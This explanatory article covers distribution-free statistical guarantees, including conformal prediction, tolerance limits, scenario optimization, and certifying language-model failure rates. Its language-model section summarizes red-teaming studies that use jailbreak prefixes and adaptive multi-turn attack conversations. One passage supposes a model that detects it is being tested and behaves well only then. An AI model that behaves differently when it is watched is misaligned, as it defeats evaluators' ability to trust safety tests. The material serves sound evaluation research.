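In *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) score each example for a classifier as one minus the probability that the model gives to the correct label. If the threshold is 0.85, the output contains every label with a probability of at least 15%, which may mean one label for a clear picture and several for a confusing one. The guarantee holds for any model and any score, but a poor score makes the sets too large to be useful.

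By the same argument as for the next pin off the production line, the new case's score is among the lowest 901 of all 1,001 scores with probability 901/1,001, or just over 90%. So the threshold is a prediction limit on the model's error.

### What one calibration set gives

The 90% is therefore an average over all the calibration sets the developers might have collected. They have only one, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) stresses that the average guarantee does not ensure coverage near the target for that set.

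Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, worked out the guarantee that holds for a single calibration set. Once the model is fixed, its scores on the calibration cases are a random sample of numbers, and the threshold is an order statistic of that sample. The covered fraction therefore follows the same beta distribution as in Wilks's tolerance limits. Vovk notes in an appendix that the result can be deduced from Scheffe and Tukey's 1945 theorem by applying Wilks's method to the scores.

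For the robot, the true coverage of the 901st smallest error has a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points, and the confidence that it is at least 90% is only about 52%. To raise this confidence to 95%, the developers can use the same binomial sum as for the pins, which puts the threshold at the 916th smallest of the 1,000 errors. If that error is 0.32 m, the stronger guarantee makes the robot's margin 2 cm wider on each side. The table gives the ranks for other calibration sets with the same 90% target.

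| Calibration cases | Usual rank | True coverage for 95% of calibration sets | Rank for 95% confidence | Average coverage at that rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91st | 83.6% to 95.1% | 96th | 95.0% |
| 1,000 | 901st | 88.1% to 91.8% | 916th | 91.5% |
| 10,000 | 9,001st | 89.4% to 90.6% | 9,050th | 90.5% |

*Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* recommends 1,000 held-out cases as a rule of thumb for a 90% target, because coverage then falls between 88% and 92% about 96% of the time. With 100 cases, the usual threshold has about a one in 18 chance of covering less than 85%. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) warns about this variation in coverage for models that stand in for slow engineering simulations.

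With 100 cases, the stronger guarantee also requires a conservative limit, partly because ranks are whole numbers. The 95th smallest score gives 94% confidence, which is slightly too little, so the limit has to be the 96th, which gives 97.6%. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) calls this conservatism a major limitation of Wilks's method for small and moderate samples. Vovk also gives a simple formula based on Hoeffding's inequality, but it is more conservative. With 1,000 cases, it would require the 940th smallest error instead of the 916th.

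Splitting the data also prevents the model from learning from the calibration cases. Full conformal prediction uses every case for both training and calibration. But according to *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026), a guarantee for one particular data set then requires assuming that the training algorithm is stable, which roughly means that changing one case hardly changes the fitted model.

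### Prediction sets with a stated confidence

Some researchers design their methods to give the stronger guarantee from the start. Park, Matni and colleagues (2020) do this in *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction*. The term PAC, "probably approximately correct", comes from learning theory. "Approximately" refers to the covered fraction and "probably" to the confidence. Their algorithm uses the binomial sum to find the largest allowable number of calibration misses, then sets the threshold so that no more than that many true labels fall outside their prediction sets. They acknowledge that their main theorem is equivalent to one of Vovk's.

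They tried it on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, with 20,000 calibration images. For a target of 99% coverage with 99.999% confidence, the binomial sum allows 142 misses, or 0.71% of the calibration images. On separate test images, the sets missed the true label 0.66% of the time for the network AlexNet and 0.61% for the network GoogLeNet, both inside the 1% limit. A general-purpose bound from learning theory would have failed here, because with 20,000 images it adds a safety margin of 3.5 percentage points, more than the entire 1% error allowance.

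The guarantee does not limit how large the sets are. AlexNet's top prediction is wrong for 47.8% of images, compared with 29.4% for GoogLeNet, and AlexNet needs larger sets to reach the same coverage.

Recording only whether a prediction covers the truth is sometimes too coarse. A program that outlines polyps in images of the bowel will nearly always miss a few pixels, so it is more useful to measure how many it misses. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) extends tolerance regions to losses of this kind. In the paper's polyp experiment, the loss is the share of a polyp's pixels that the output leaves out, averaged over the polyps in the image. The program marks every pixel whose score is above a cut-off, so lowering the cut-off adds pixels.

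The procedure calculates an upper confidence bound on the average loss for each cut-off. It then chooses the highest cut-off at which the bound is below the limit and stays below it for every lower cut-off. Trying many cut-offs requires no correction, unlike the many tests in ε-ProVe, because lowering the cut-off adds pixels, which can only reduce the loss. The procedure therefore goes wrong only if the bound is too low at the single cut-off where the true loss equals the limit, which happens with probability at most δ.

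Bates and colleagues used 1,000 of their 1,781 images for calibration in each random split. They aimed for an average loss of at most 10%, with 90% confidence. The simplest Hoeffding bound would have required an average loss below 6.6% on the calibration images. They instead used tighter bounds that take advantage of low variation between images. The procedure kept the loss under control, and the marked areas were comparable in size to the polyps. But because the limit applies to an average, the program could meet it while missing every polyp in one image out of ten, if it marked all the others perfectly.

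As a rough guide, Bates and colleagues suggest about 1,000 calibration cases for a 10% limit, a few thousand for 1% and about 10,000 for 0.1%. With fewer cases, the guarantee still holds but the sets are larger than they need to be.

### Designs fitted to random constraints

Engineers in optimization and control arrived at the same binomial sum while working on a different problem. They often have to choose a design that satisfies a constraint for nearly every value of an uncertain quantity, such as wind speed. In the scenario approach, they draw N values at random and find the best design that satisfies the constraint for all of them. They then need to know how likely that design is to violate the constraint for a new value.

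In 2008, Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, gave a bound that cannot be improved without further assumptions. If the problem is convex and has d decision variables, the confidence that the violation probability is at most ε is no less than

1 − Σ (from i = 0 to d − 1) C(N, i)·ε^i·(1 − ε)^(N−i).

With one variable, the sum has a single term, so the confidence is 1 − (1 − ε)^N. Substituting R for 1 − ε gives Wilks's formula, 1 − R^N. Finding the smallest limit that is at least as large as each of the pin inspector's 59 diameters is a scenario problem with one variable.

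Each additional variable increases the number of random constraints needed by as much as leaving out one more of Murphy's blocks would, so a design with three variables needs 124 random constraints for 95% coverage at 95% confidence.

Campi and Garatti scatter 1,650 random points on a plane and fit the vertically narrowest strip that contains them all, choosing three variables, the strip's slope, height and width. With 99.999% confidence, the strip contains at least 99% of the population. An earlier bound gave a meaningless confidence of −47.4 for the same problem. For ten variables, a 1% violation limit and 99.999% confidence, their formula reduced the required number of constraints from 8,675 to 2,942.

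The same points both shape and certify the strip, which was not allowed for the boxes cut by decision trees. It is allowed here because only three points determine the strip, and removing any of the others would not change it. In a convex problem, the number of these supporting constraints never exceeds the number of variables, however many constraints the engineer draws. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so a developer cannot use the theorem to certify a network on its own training data by counting its weights.

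In predictive control, where a controller repeatedly plans a few steps ahead, each random constraint can be one sampled sequence of disturbances. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) notes that very high confidence requires few extra samples, as with Wilks's formula. When a design must meet several criteria, bounding each risk separately does not rule out all of them being near their limits at once. *Scenario theory for multi-criteria data-driven decision making* (2026) bounds the risks jointly and can exclude some of these extreme combinations at the same overall confidence.

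An engineer may also drop the most restrictive constraints, just as an inspector may set the limit at the third-thickest pin. The robot's threshold, for example, is the smallest number that is at least as large as every calibration error left after the developers drop the 84 largest. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, proved that split conformal prediction reduces to a one-variable scenario problem of this kind. O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, also worked in the reverse direction and recovered known scenario bounds from conformal prediction. A 2026 follow-up with the same main title extends the link to controller designs with dropped constraints, but describes that result as more an interpretation than a stronger theorem.

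### Safe starting states for cars and rockets

Lin and Bansal used the method to correct networks that mark safe states. In their first problem, three cars must not collide. The state has nine dimensions, with two coordinates and a heading for each car. The traditional method solves an equation on a grid and becomes impractical beyond about five dimensions, so a neural network instead learns a value for every starting state. The value should be positive if steering can keep the cars apart, and zero or negative if a collision is unavoidable. Control engineers call the set of states where a collision is unavoidable a backward reachable tube.

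The network makes mistakes, so some states with positive values lead to collisions. Lin and Bansal therefore call a state safe only if its value exceeds some positive level. Their earlier method raised that level until no sampled state above it led to a collision, so a few errors could shrink the safe set drastically. Their new method allows some collisions among the samples and uses the Clopper–Pearson bound to calculate what share of the set is guaranteed to be safe. This increased the safe volume from 0.56 to 0.81, while the guaranteed safe share fell only from 99.999% to 99.974%.

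In one test, 731 of 3,684,118 simulated starts ended in a collision, so at least 99.979% of the marked volume is safe, with 90% confidence. Lin and Bansal normally use a confidence of 1 − 10⁻¹⁶, which lowers the figure only to about 99.97%. Such high confidence is useful because they search for the largest safe set that passes. If they tried a million levels fixed in advance, the chance of any false pass would still be below one in a billion.

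Their paper also says that the safe share follows a beta distribution. Strictly, the safe share of a fixed set is a fixed number, and the beta distribution describes the coverage of a threshold that varies with the sample. The bound is still correct because it is the ordinary binomial bound.

When a network is poor, raising the level discards too much. Lin and Bansal therefore retrained their networks on the outcomes of simulated runs and applied the same test, requiring at least 99.99% of the marked volume to be safe. The safe volume for the three cars grew only from 0.782 to 0.80. For a rocket that must reach a landing zone, it grew from 0.334 to 0.366. With no-go zones around the landing site, the original network had no safe volume at this standard, and the retrained one had 0.19. These figures are for simulated vehicles without outside disturbances, which Lin and Bansal leave to future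 work.

### Groups that the average hides

Coverage can be 90% overall but much lower in a subgroup. Suppose a tenth of the robot's pictures are taken at night, and the network's errors are 2.2 times as large at night as in daylight. If both sets of errors follow a bell curve, a margin of 0.30 m covers 93% of the daylight errors and 60% of the night ones. More calibration data would not help, because the margin would settle at the same 0.30 m.

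Vovk tested a spam filter with a target error rate of 5%, using 999 of the data set's 4,601 messages for calibration and 1,000 for testing. Over eight random splits, the average error rate was 5.75%, close to the target, but it was 3.64% for legitimate email and 9.06% for spam.

The remedy is to set a separate threshold for each group. With separate thresholds, the error rate was 5.10% for email and 5.15% for spam, but the share of messages for which the filter could not decide and output both labels rose from 0.41% to 1.15%. Error rates can still differ between other groups. Under the single threshold, the error rate was 6.70% for messages with few dollar signs and 2.86% for those with many, and separate thresholds for email and spam are not designed to fix that difference.

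Small groups also make the thresholds less precise, and Vovk advises against groups of fewer than about 100 cases. The robot's 1,000 pictures include only 100 taken at night. A margin that covers exactly 90% of night cases would be 0.59 m, but to be 95% confident of covering 90%, the developers have to use the 96th smallest of the 100 errors, which is typically about 0.70 m. If they divided the 1,000 pictures into ten groups of 100 and wanted 95% confidence in all ten thresholds at once, they would need the 98th smallest error in each group.

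The smallest possible group is a single input. Vovk proved that, without assumptions about the distribution, a method can't guarantee coverage for every input and still give useful predictions. If it guaranteed 90% coverage at each input, then for almost any input that never recurs exactly, it would have to output an infinitely long interval at least 90% of the time. A classifier's sets would have to contain, on average, at least 90% of all the labels.

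A better score can bring the groups' coverage closer together without separate thresholds. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a method in which the model learns to predict the 5th and 95th percentiles of the answer for each input, and calibration then moves both ends by the same amount, so the interval can be wide at night and narrow by day. How well this works depends on the model. *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) shows that if the model has the wrong form, such as a straight line fitted to a wave, coverage at particular inputs can stay far from the target however much data there is.

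### When the data drift

The model's training data may come from anywhere, but Bates and colleagues point out that the calibration cases must come from the same distribution as the cases in use. If the robot starts working a longer shift and half of its pictures are now taken at night, the single 0.30 m margin covers 77% of cases instead of 90%. Separate thresholds for day and night would each keep their coverage whatever the mixture, but they protect only against changes in the proportions of groups the developers thought of.

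If the developers know how the mixture has changed, they can reweight the old calibration cases instead. Each night picture then counts five times as much as before and each daytime picture about half as much. This restores the average guarantee if the errors within each group have not changed, but it reduces precision. By a standard rule of thumb, the 1,000 weighted cases give only as much precision as about 360 unweighted ones, because a few night pictures account for half the total weight.

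Reweighting can't correct for a scratched lens, because the scratch changes the errors themselves. The developers then need new measurements. If they calibrate on only the latest 100 trips, the limits adapt quickly, but the small sample again requires wide margins, and the lens may get worse during those trips.

A robot that learns the true distance soon after each estimate can also keep adjusting its margin. It might widen the margin by 9 mm after every miss and narrow it by 1 mm after every hit. The margin can stay within a limited range only if about one case in ten is a miss, so the long-run miss rate approaches 10% even if the data keep changing. This rate is again an average, now over time, so the robot could still miss many times in a row on the day the lens gets scratched.

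## Bounding the failure rate of language models

A large language model takes a text, called a prompt, and writes a response one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. A tester can draw points evenly over the delivery robot's box because distance and speed each have a lowest and a highest value, but prompts have no such range. Drawing tokens evenly from the vocabulary produces gibberish, and a model that handles gibberish safely may still fail on ordinary requests. Anyone who certifies a language model therefore has to choose a distribution of prompts.

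### Specifying the prompts

In *Understanding Understanding*, Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024) proposed testing whether a model understands a subject by asking it a random sample from a fixed set of allowed questions. A model can pass with some wrong answers, but it must avoid ridiculous ones. In *Lumos* (2025), the tester writes the prompt distribution as a short program, and the software draws independent prompts from it and calculates a Clopper–Pearson interval for the failure rate.

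The response is usually random too, because the model samples each token from a probability distribution. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues that testing only one response per prompt, generated by choosing the likeliest token at each step, underestimates risk. Suppose a prompt leads to a harmful response 1% of the time. The response tested will probably be harmless, but if 100 users send the prompt, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets a harmful response.

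The tester should therefore draw a prompt and a response together, using the same settings as in deployment, and count the pair as one trial. Wilks's formula then applies as before.

### Certificates for bias and for conversations

In 2024, Chaudhary, Jain and Singh applied binomial bounds to knowledge comprehension, using questions built from chains of linked facts. Later that year, *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2024) used the same bounds to measure whether a model responds differently when only the gender or race in a prompt changes. Each trial uses two prompts that differ only in gender or race. A program adds the same random prefix to both, and a bias detector compares the responses.

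Nine models were tested on 250 pairs of prompts that differed in gender, with 50 prefixes drawn for each pair. When the prefixes were random tokens, nearly every pair of responses passed the check for bias. The average interval for the unbiased share was about 92% to 100% for every model. This is almost the best possible result, since 50 passes out of 50 give an interval of 93% to 100%.

Other prefixes were random variations on jailbreaks, which are texts designed to get around a model's safety training. With these, the average interval was 22% to 42% for Mistral-7B, 44% to 67% for GPT-3.5, 80% to 96% for GPT-4 and 92% to 100% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without a prefix, all nine models scored above 99%.

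Each of these figures is an average of 250 separate intervals, so the stated 95% confidence does not apply to it. The averages are also wider than they need to be, because the 12,500 trials behind each one are enough to estimate a model's overall rate to within about one percentage point.

In *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) certified whole conversations, in which an attacker approaches a harmful goal through a series of milder questions. They took 68 goals from a public benchmark, 28 about chemical and biological weapons and 40 about cybercrime. For each goal, they had language models write questions about related people and books, kept 100 of the questions, and linked those with similar meanings to form a graph.

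A random conversation is a sequence of these questions, drawn by one of four rules. Under one rule, the program picks questions independently and puts a jailbreak in front of some of them. Under another, the program imitates an attacker who adapts, so the next question tends to move closer to the goal after an answer and away from it after a refusal.

They drew 50 conversations for each goal and rule, and another model, GPT-4o, judged whether any response revealed the harmful information. The table shows the median limits of the 95% intervals for cybercrime.

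| Model | Random questions, some with a jailbreak | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0% to 7.1% | 0% to 7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8% to 20.5% | 19.5% to 46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.6% to 31.4% | 31.8% to 60.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.4% to 66.3% | 39.3% to 68.2% |
| Mistral Large | 65.2% to 89.2% | 56.5% to 83.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1% to 93.5% | 54.3% to 81.3% |

The failure rate depends heavily on the choice of distribution. For Claude Sonnet 4, the intervals correspond to four or five failures in 50 conversations under the first rule and 16 in 50 under the second. DeepSeek-R1 did better against the adaptive attacker than against random questions with jailbreaks. The adaptive rule also gives each model a different population of conversations, because the next question depends on whether the model refused the previous one.

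Fifty conversations can show that a model is unsafe, but they are too few to show that it is very safe. Nova Premier typically had no failures, but even a one-sided 95% confidence bound only puts its failure rate below 5.8%.

### Three million clean prompts

A developer with many users needs a much lower limit. The zero-failure test requires about three million independent prompts without a failure (ln 0.05 / ln 0.999999) to show at 95% confidence that fewer than one response in a million is harmful. If one prompt fails, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million. A model that just meets the limit would still produce about 1,000 harmful responses in a billion uses. To be 95% sure of no failure in the next billion uses, the developer would need to test 19 billion prompts without a failure, by the same 19N rule as for the pins.

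Engineers had this argument in the early 1990s about aircraft software, for which the usual target was at most one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, showed that no practical amount of testing could confirm such a rate. Confirming it at 95% confidence would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini made a similar argument about prediction in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If a program has run for some time without failing, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run equally long again without failing is only about one half.

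Language models are easier to test than aircraft in one respect, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. If each response takes a second, 1,000 copies can answer three million prompts in 50 minutes. If each trial is an hour of work by an AI agent, three million trials take 10,000 copies twelve and a half days. Computing time is often not the main obstacle to bounding a failure rate at one in a million, but it becomes an obstacle at one in a billion.

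Developers may reply that they have evidence besides the test, such as experience with similar systems or knowledge of the design. Littlewood and Strigini accepted this in principle, but such evidence has to be very strong if testing alone falls far short of the target. Suppose a test shows that a model produces fewer than one harmful response in a million, and a separate filter misses only 0.1% of harmful responses. Multiplying the two rates gives fewer than one in a billion, but only if the filter works equally well on this model's harmful responses. Butler and Finelli objected to similar calculations for backup programs because the calculations assume that the programs fail independently, which no feasible test can confirm at such low rates.

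### Making rare failures common

Another approach, importance sampling, is to draw prompts from a different distribution, in which failures are common, and correct for the change. If the original distribution gives a prompt x probability p(x) and the new one gives it q(x), a failure on x counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1.

Suppose one prompt in a million causes a failure, and the new distribution makes every such prompt 100,000 times as common. Then a tenth of the new prompts cause failures. In a sample of 1,000, about 100 fail. Each failure is weighted by 1/100,000, so the estimate is 100/1,000 × 1/100,000, or one in a million. The method is right on average, but the estimate from a single run can be far too low. If the new distribution almost never produces some kind of failing prompt, the sample will probably contain none of that kind, and the tester will not know that anything is missing.

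*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested methods for estimating how often a random input makes a given token the model's top choice, using small language models with one, two and four layers. Wu and Hilton first ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each of eight distributions to find the true probabilities, and selected tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then used each method to estimate these probabilities from only 65,536 runs of the model.

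Two importance sampling methods used gradients to find inputs that favour the chosen token. Another method split each activation (the numbers inside the network) into two parts and combined every first part with every second part, which turned 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. This method is valid only if the two parts are independent. Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by the recombination method, and both beat ordinary sampling.

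The scoring rule penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. The penalty is 6.7 points for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. It would be infinite for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them, using a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a developer would not have those probabilities. They also found that importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest tokens, because it never finds an input that produces them, while recombining activations tends to overestimate.

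Parulekar and Liu propose applying multi-level splitting to a model's activations, where Webb and colleagues had applied it to the inputs of other networks. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, multi-level splitting beat recombination on the one- and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, recombination could do better because its errors are usually overestimates, which a safety auditor may prefer to underestimates.

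*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies importance sampling to the responses instead of the prompts. The method alters a model's activations to create an unsafe version, samples responses from that version, and reweights them by how likely the original model was to produce them.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) points out that none of these estimates comes with a guarantee. Its method gives a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of harmful output for one fixed prompt. A program searches for harmful openings that the model could write and multiplies the token probabilities along each one. If it finds two separate openings with probabilities of 20 and 10 in a million, the probability of harmful output is at least 30 in a million. The bound holds however poor the search is, provided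 that the classifier is right and that no continuation can make a harmful opening harmless. The method can prove that a model fails too often, but not that it is safe, because the search may miss harmful openings.

### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

A robot's braking force tells a tester more than a pass does, and a prompt's probability of causing harm tells more than one harmless response. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to predict the worst prompt in a much larger set than the one they test. They take the ten riskiest prompts in the test and fit a straight line, relying on extreme value theory for the shape of the tail. If p is the probability of harm for the riskiest of n prompts, the line implies

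−ln p = C·n^(−k),

where C and k come from the fit.

For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts causes harm once in 22,000 responses, so −ln p is 10, and the riskiest of 1,000 causes it once in 150, so −ln p is 5. Each tenfold increase in n halves −ln p. The forecast for 100,000 prompts is then 1.25, so the riskiest of them would cause harm in 29% of responses.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. The researchers made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these requests and compared the forecasts with the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 other requests. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful response.

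The forecasts had an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50, compared with 2.4 for a method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. They were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If the 1.7 average covers the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

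The forecasts did better in a smaller experiment that counted any response containing a key piece of information. Their average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5, and they were correct in 75% of cases about whether the riskiest prompt would succeed more than half the time.

These results make the method useful for deciding where to look for problems before release. They do not give a developer a bound with a stated confidence, because the line depends on ten prompts and the forecasts have no error limits. The largest tests extended only about three orders of magnitude beyond the sample, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the prompts in use come from a different distribution.

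### Prompts from one template

A tester who needs three million prompts will probably generate them, for instance from 300 templates with 10,000 variations each. If the model's behaviour depends only on the template, the test contains 300 independent trials instead of three million. Observing no failures then supports an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate, rather than one in a million.

Partial dependence also greatly reduces the effective sample size. When the prompts come in groups of m, a standard rule of thumb is to divide the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. With 10,000 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.01, three million prompts are equivalent to about 30,000 independent ones, and the limit on the failure rate is about one in 10,000.

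Chaudhary and colleagues' results show how much shared wording can matter. Each of their jailbreak mixtures contains all the instructions of one main jailbreak, apart from a few randomly changed tokens. The main jailbreak alone lowered Mistral-7B's unbiased share from 100% to 41% and GPT-3.5's from 99.5% to 50.2%. The draws from the mixture were independent, so the intervals are valid for that mixture, but they provide little evidence about other kinds of jailbreak.

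The same problem arises in Wang and colleagues' study, where the 50 conversations for each goal are independent draws from one set of 100 questions. To make a claim about new questions on the same subject, a tester would have to write a new set for each conversation or treat each set as a single trial.

### When the grader is wrong

People cannot read three million responses, so a program has to grade them. If it wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000, a perfectly safe model will receive about 300 flags and fail the zero-failure test. People can check those 300 responses and remove the false alarms, but this won't find harmful responses that the program missed.

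Missed failures are harder to correct because they are hidden among millions of responses that passed. If the grader misses 20% of harmful responses, a limit of one in a million becomes 1.25 in a million. The tester can bound the miss rate by running a zero-failure test on the grader with a random sample of known failures. But the known failures have to resemble the unknown ones. If the sample leaves out a kind of harm that the grader never recognizes, the grader could pass the test and still miss every failure the model produces.

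In the bias study, Chaudhary and colleagues' detector for gender bias agreed with human judgement in 76% of cases. If it disagrees equally often in the certified trials, the measured share of unbiased responses could be off by up to 24 percentage points. GPT-4's interval of 80% to 96% would then widen to between 56% and 100%. The error may be much smaller because false alarms and misses partly cancel out, but the stated 95% confidence does not account for the detector's mistakes.

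Graders also disagree with one another. In *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2025), the overall bias rate for this kind of comparison was 26%, but it differed significantly between graders. *Compared to What?* (2026) points out that models often respond differently to harmless rewording, so even with a perfect grader, a difference between two responses may have nothing to do with gender or race. The paper therefore uses paraphrases as a baseline. If 10% of paraphrased pairs differ, a rate of 12% for pairs with different genders is only weak evidence of bias.

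### When the model recognizes a test

A model might also detect that it is being tested and behave well only then. If no kind of input is more than c times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most c times the bound certified by the test. But if every test prompt contains some sign that it is a test, and prompts in use can lack that sign, then some prompts in use have zero probability in the test and no finite c exists. Even three million test prompts without a failure would then put no limit on the failure rate in use.

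The test is still informative if the model sometimes overlooks the sign that a prompt is a test. If it does so for 1% of the test prompts, and these are otherwise like real ones, the test includes about 30,000 informative trials. A test with no failures then bounds the failure rate in use at about one in 10,000. To calculate this bound, the tester has to know how often the model overlooks the sign.

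Wu and Hilton suggest drawing inputs from a distribution wide enough to give every possible real input a nonzero probability, then estimating how often the model does something catastrophic under that distribution. Real inputs would be so rare that ordinary sampling would miss them, which is one reason Wu and Hilton want methods for estimating tiny probabilities. They have not tried this approach on a model that behaves differently in tests, and their experiments cover only single-token outputs from small models.

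A more practical step is to build the test from records of real use, because real prompts contain fewer signs of a test than invented ones. Jones and colleagues also recommend using such records, but to match the distribution of prompts. An agent that works with files and accounts may still detect that the tester's copies of them are not real.

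## What the stated confidence means once a test is passed

Suppose a tester has avoided all these problems and a model passes the 59-input test. The tester reports, with 95% confidence, that at most 5% of inputs are unsafe. Someone now has to decide how much to rely on that model.

### Before and after the sample

The 95% confidence means that a model with more than 5% unsafe inputs passes the test less than 5% of the time. The chance that a model which has passed is good also depends on how common good models were before the test, so it may not be the 95% that many readers assume.

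Jerzy Neyman, who developed the theory of confidence intervals in the 1930s, rejected the second reading. In *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015) quote him answering "obviously in the negative" to the question of whether the stated percentage applies to limits already calculated from a sample. They illustrate the difference with a deliberately silly method for estimating a population's mean. A researcher draws two values, and the interval includes every number if the first is larger and is empty otherwise. The interval contains the mean half the time, so it is a valid 50% confidence interval, but anyone who sees it knows whether it contains the mean.

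Like the 59-input test, a program that accepts one in twenty models at random passes bad models only 5% of the time, but its passes are no evidence that a model is safe. Good models pass the 59-input test far more often than bad ones do, which is why passing it is evidence of safety.

The statistician Arthur Bowley raised this objection when Neyman first presented the theory of confidence intervals, which Bowley suspected was a "confidence trick". He wanted the chance that the true value lies within the limits, and pointed out that this requires a judgement about which values were likely beforehand. According to the systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, misreading the stated confidence as this chance is still common in every group that researchers have studied, including people with long experience.

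### A thousand models

Suppose developers submit 1,000 models, of which 900 fail on 6% of inputs and 100 fail on 0.1%. Each model in the first group passes the 59-input test with probability 0.94⁵⁹, or 2.6%, so about 23 of them pass. Each model in the second group passes with probability 0.999⁵⁹, or 94%, so about 94 of them pass. About a fifth of the roughly 117 certified models therefore fail on 6% of inputs.

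The test worked as specified, rejecting over 97% of the bad models, but bad models initially outnumbered good ones nine to one. The table shows how the result changes with this ratio.

| Good models among the 1,000 | Bad models that pass | Good models that pass | Bad share of certified models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 0 | 100% |
| 100 | 23 | 94 | 20% |
| 500 | 13 | 471 | 2.7% |
| 900 | 3 | 848 | 0.3% |

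In each row, a good model is 36 times as likely to pass as a bad one, so a pass multiplies the odds that a model is good by 36. Odds of 1 to 9 become about 4 to 1. Starting from those odds, the tester would need 85 inputs without a failure to bring the share of bad models among those that pass below 5%.

Engineers who test hardware have separate names for the two probabilities. Wilson and Farrow (2019), in *Assurance for sample size determination in reliability demonstration testing*, list the classical consumer's risk, the chance that a bad product passes, and the posterior consumer's risk, the chance that a product that passed is bad. In the example, the classical risk is 2.6% and the posterior risk is 20%. *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) uses posterior risks to plan vehicle tests.

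### Retraining until a model passes

A developer whose model fails can retrain and retest it. If retraining leaves the failure rate at 6%, and each test uses fresh inputs, the probability of at least one pass in ten attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.026)¹⁰, or 23%. If every developer in the batch of 1,000 took up to ten attempts, about 208 bad models would pass along with all 100 good ones, and two thirds of the certificates would be false.

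The remedy is to set the tests in advance and count every attempt. A developer who wants up to ten attempts can divide δ by ten, which raises the number of inputs per test from 59 to 104. If the number of attempts is unknown, the first can use half of δ, the second a quarter, the third an eighth and so on. The total never exceeds δ, and the first three tests need 72, 86 and 99 inputs. Every test needs fresh inputs.

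By contrast, a tester who checks properties in a fixed order and stops at the first failure does not have to divide the allowed error among the tests. Suppose the list has ten properties and each is tested with 59 inputs. A false certificate is possible only if the first violated property on the list passes its test, and the chance of that is below 5%. Drug companies use this design to claim several benefits for one drug. Berger (2022), in *Four Types of Frequentism and Their Interplay with Bayesianism*, considers the design highly suspect, because the stated error is the same for one claim as for a hundred, and few people would bet that all hundred were correct.

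### Starting from a prior

Bayesian statisticians calculate the probability that Bowley wanted. They describe what they believe about the failure rate before the test as a probability distribution, called the prior, and use the test result to update it to a posterior. The simplest prior is uniform, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After n inputs without a failure, the posterior density of a failure rate p is (n + 1)(1 − p)^n. Adding this up from 0 to 1 − R gives the probability that the model meets the limit:

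1 − R^(n+1).

For 59 inputs and R = 95%, this probability is 95.4%, almost the same as the classical confidence of 95.15%. A Bayesian needs one input fewer to reach the same figure. This agreement depends on the uniform prior, so it does not show that the common reading is harmless in general.

That prior gives a model only a 5% chance of meeting the 5% limit, but it also gives a 50% chance that the model fails on more than half of its inputs, and such a model would almost certainly fail on at least one of the 59 test inputs. Very little of the prior lies just above 5%, where bad models are most likely to pass. Suppose instead that a developer's models have always failed on between 4% and 8% of inputs, with every rate in that range equally likely. The chance of meeting the limit is then 25% before the test and only 51% after a pass.

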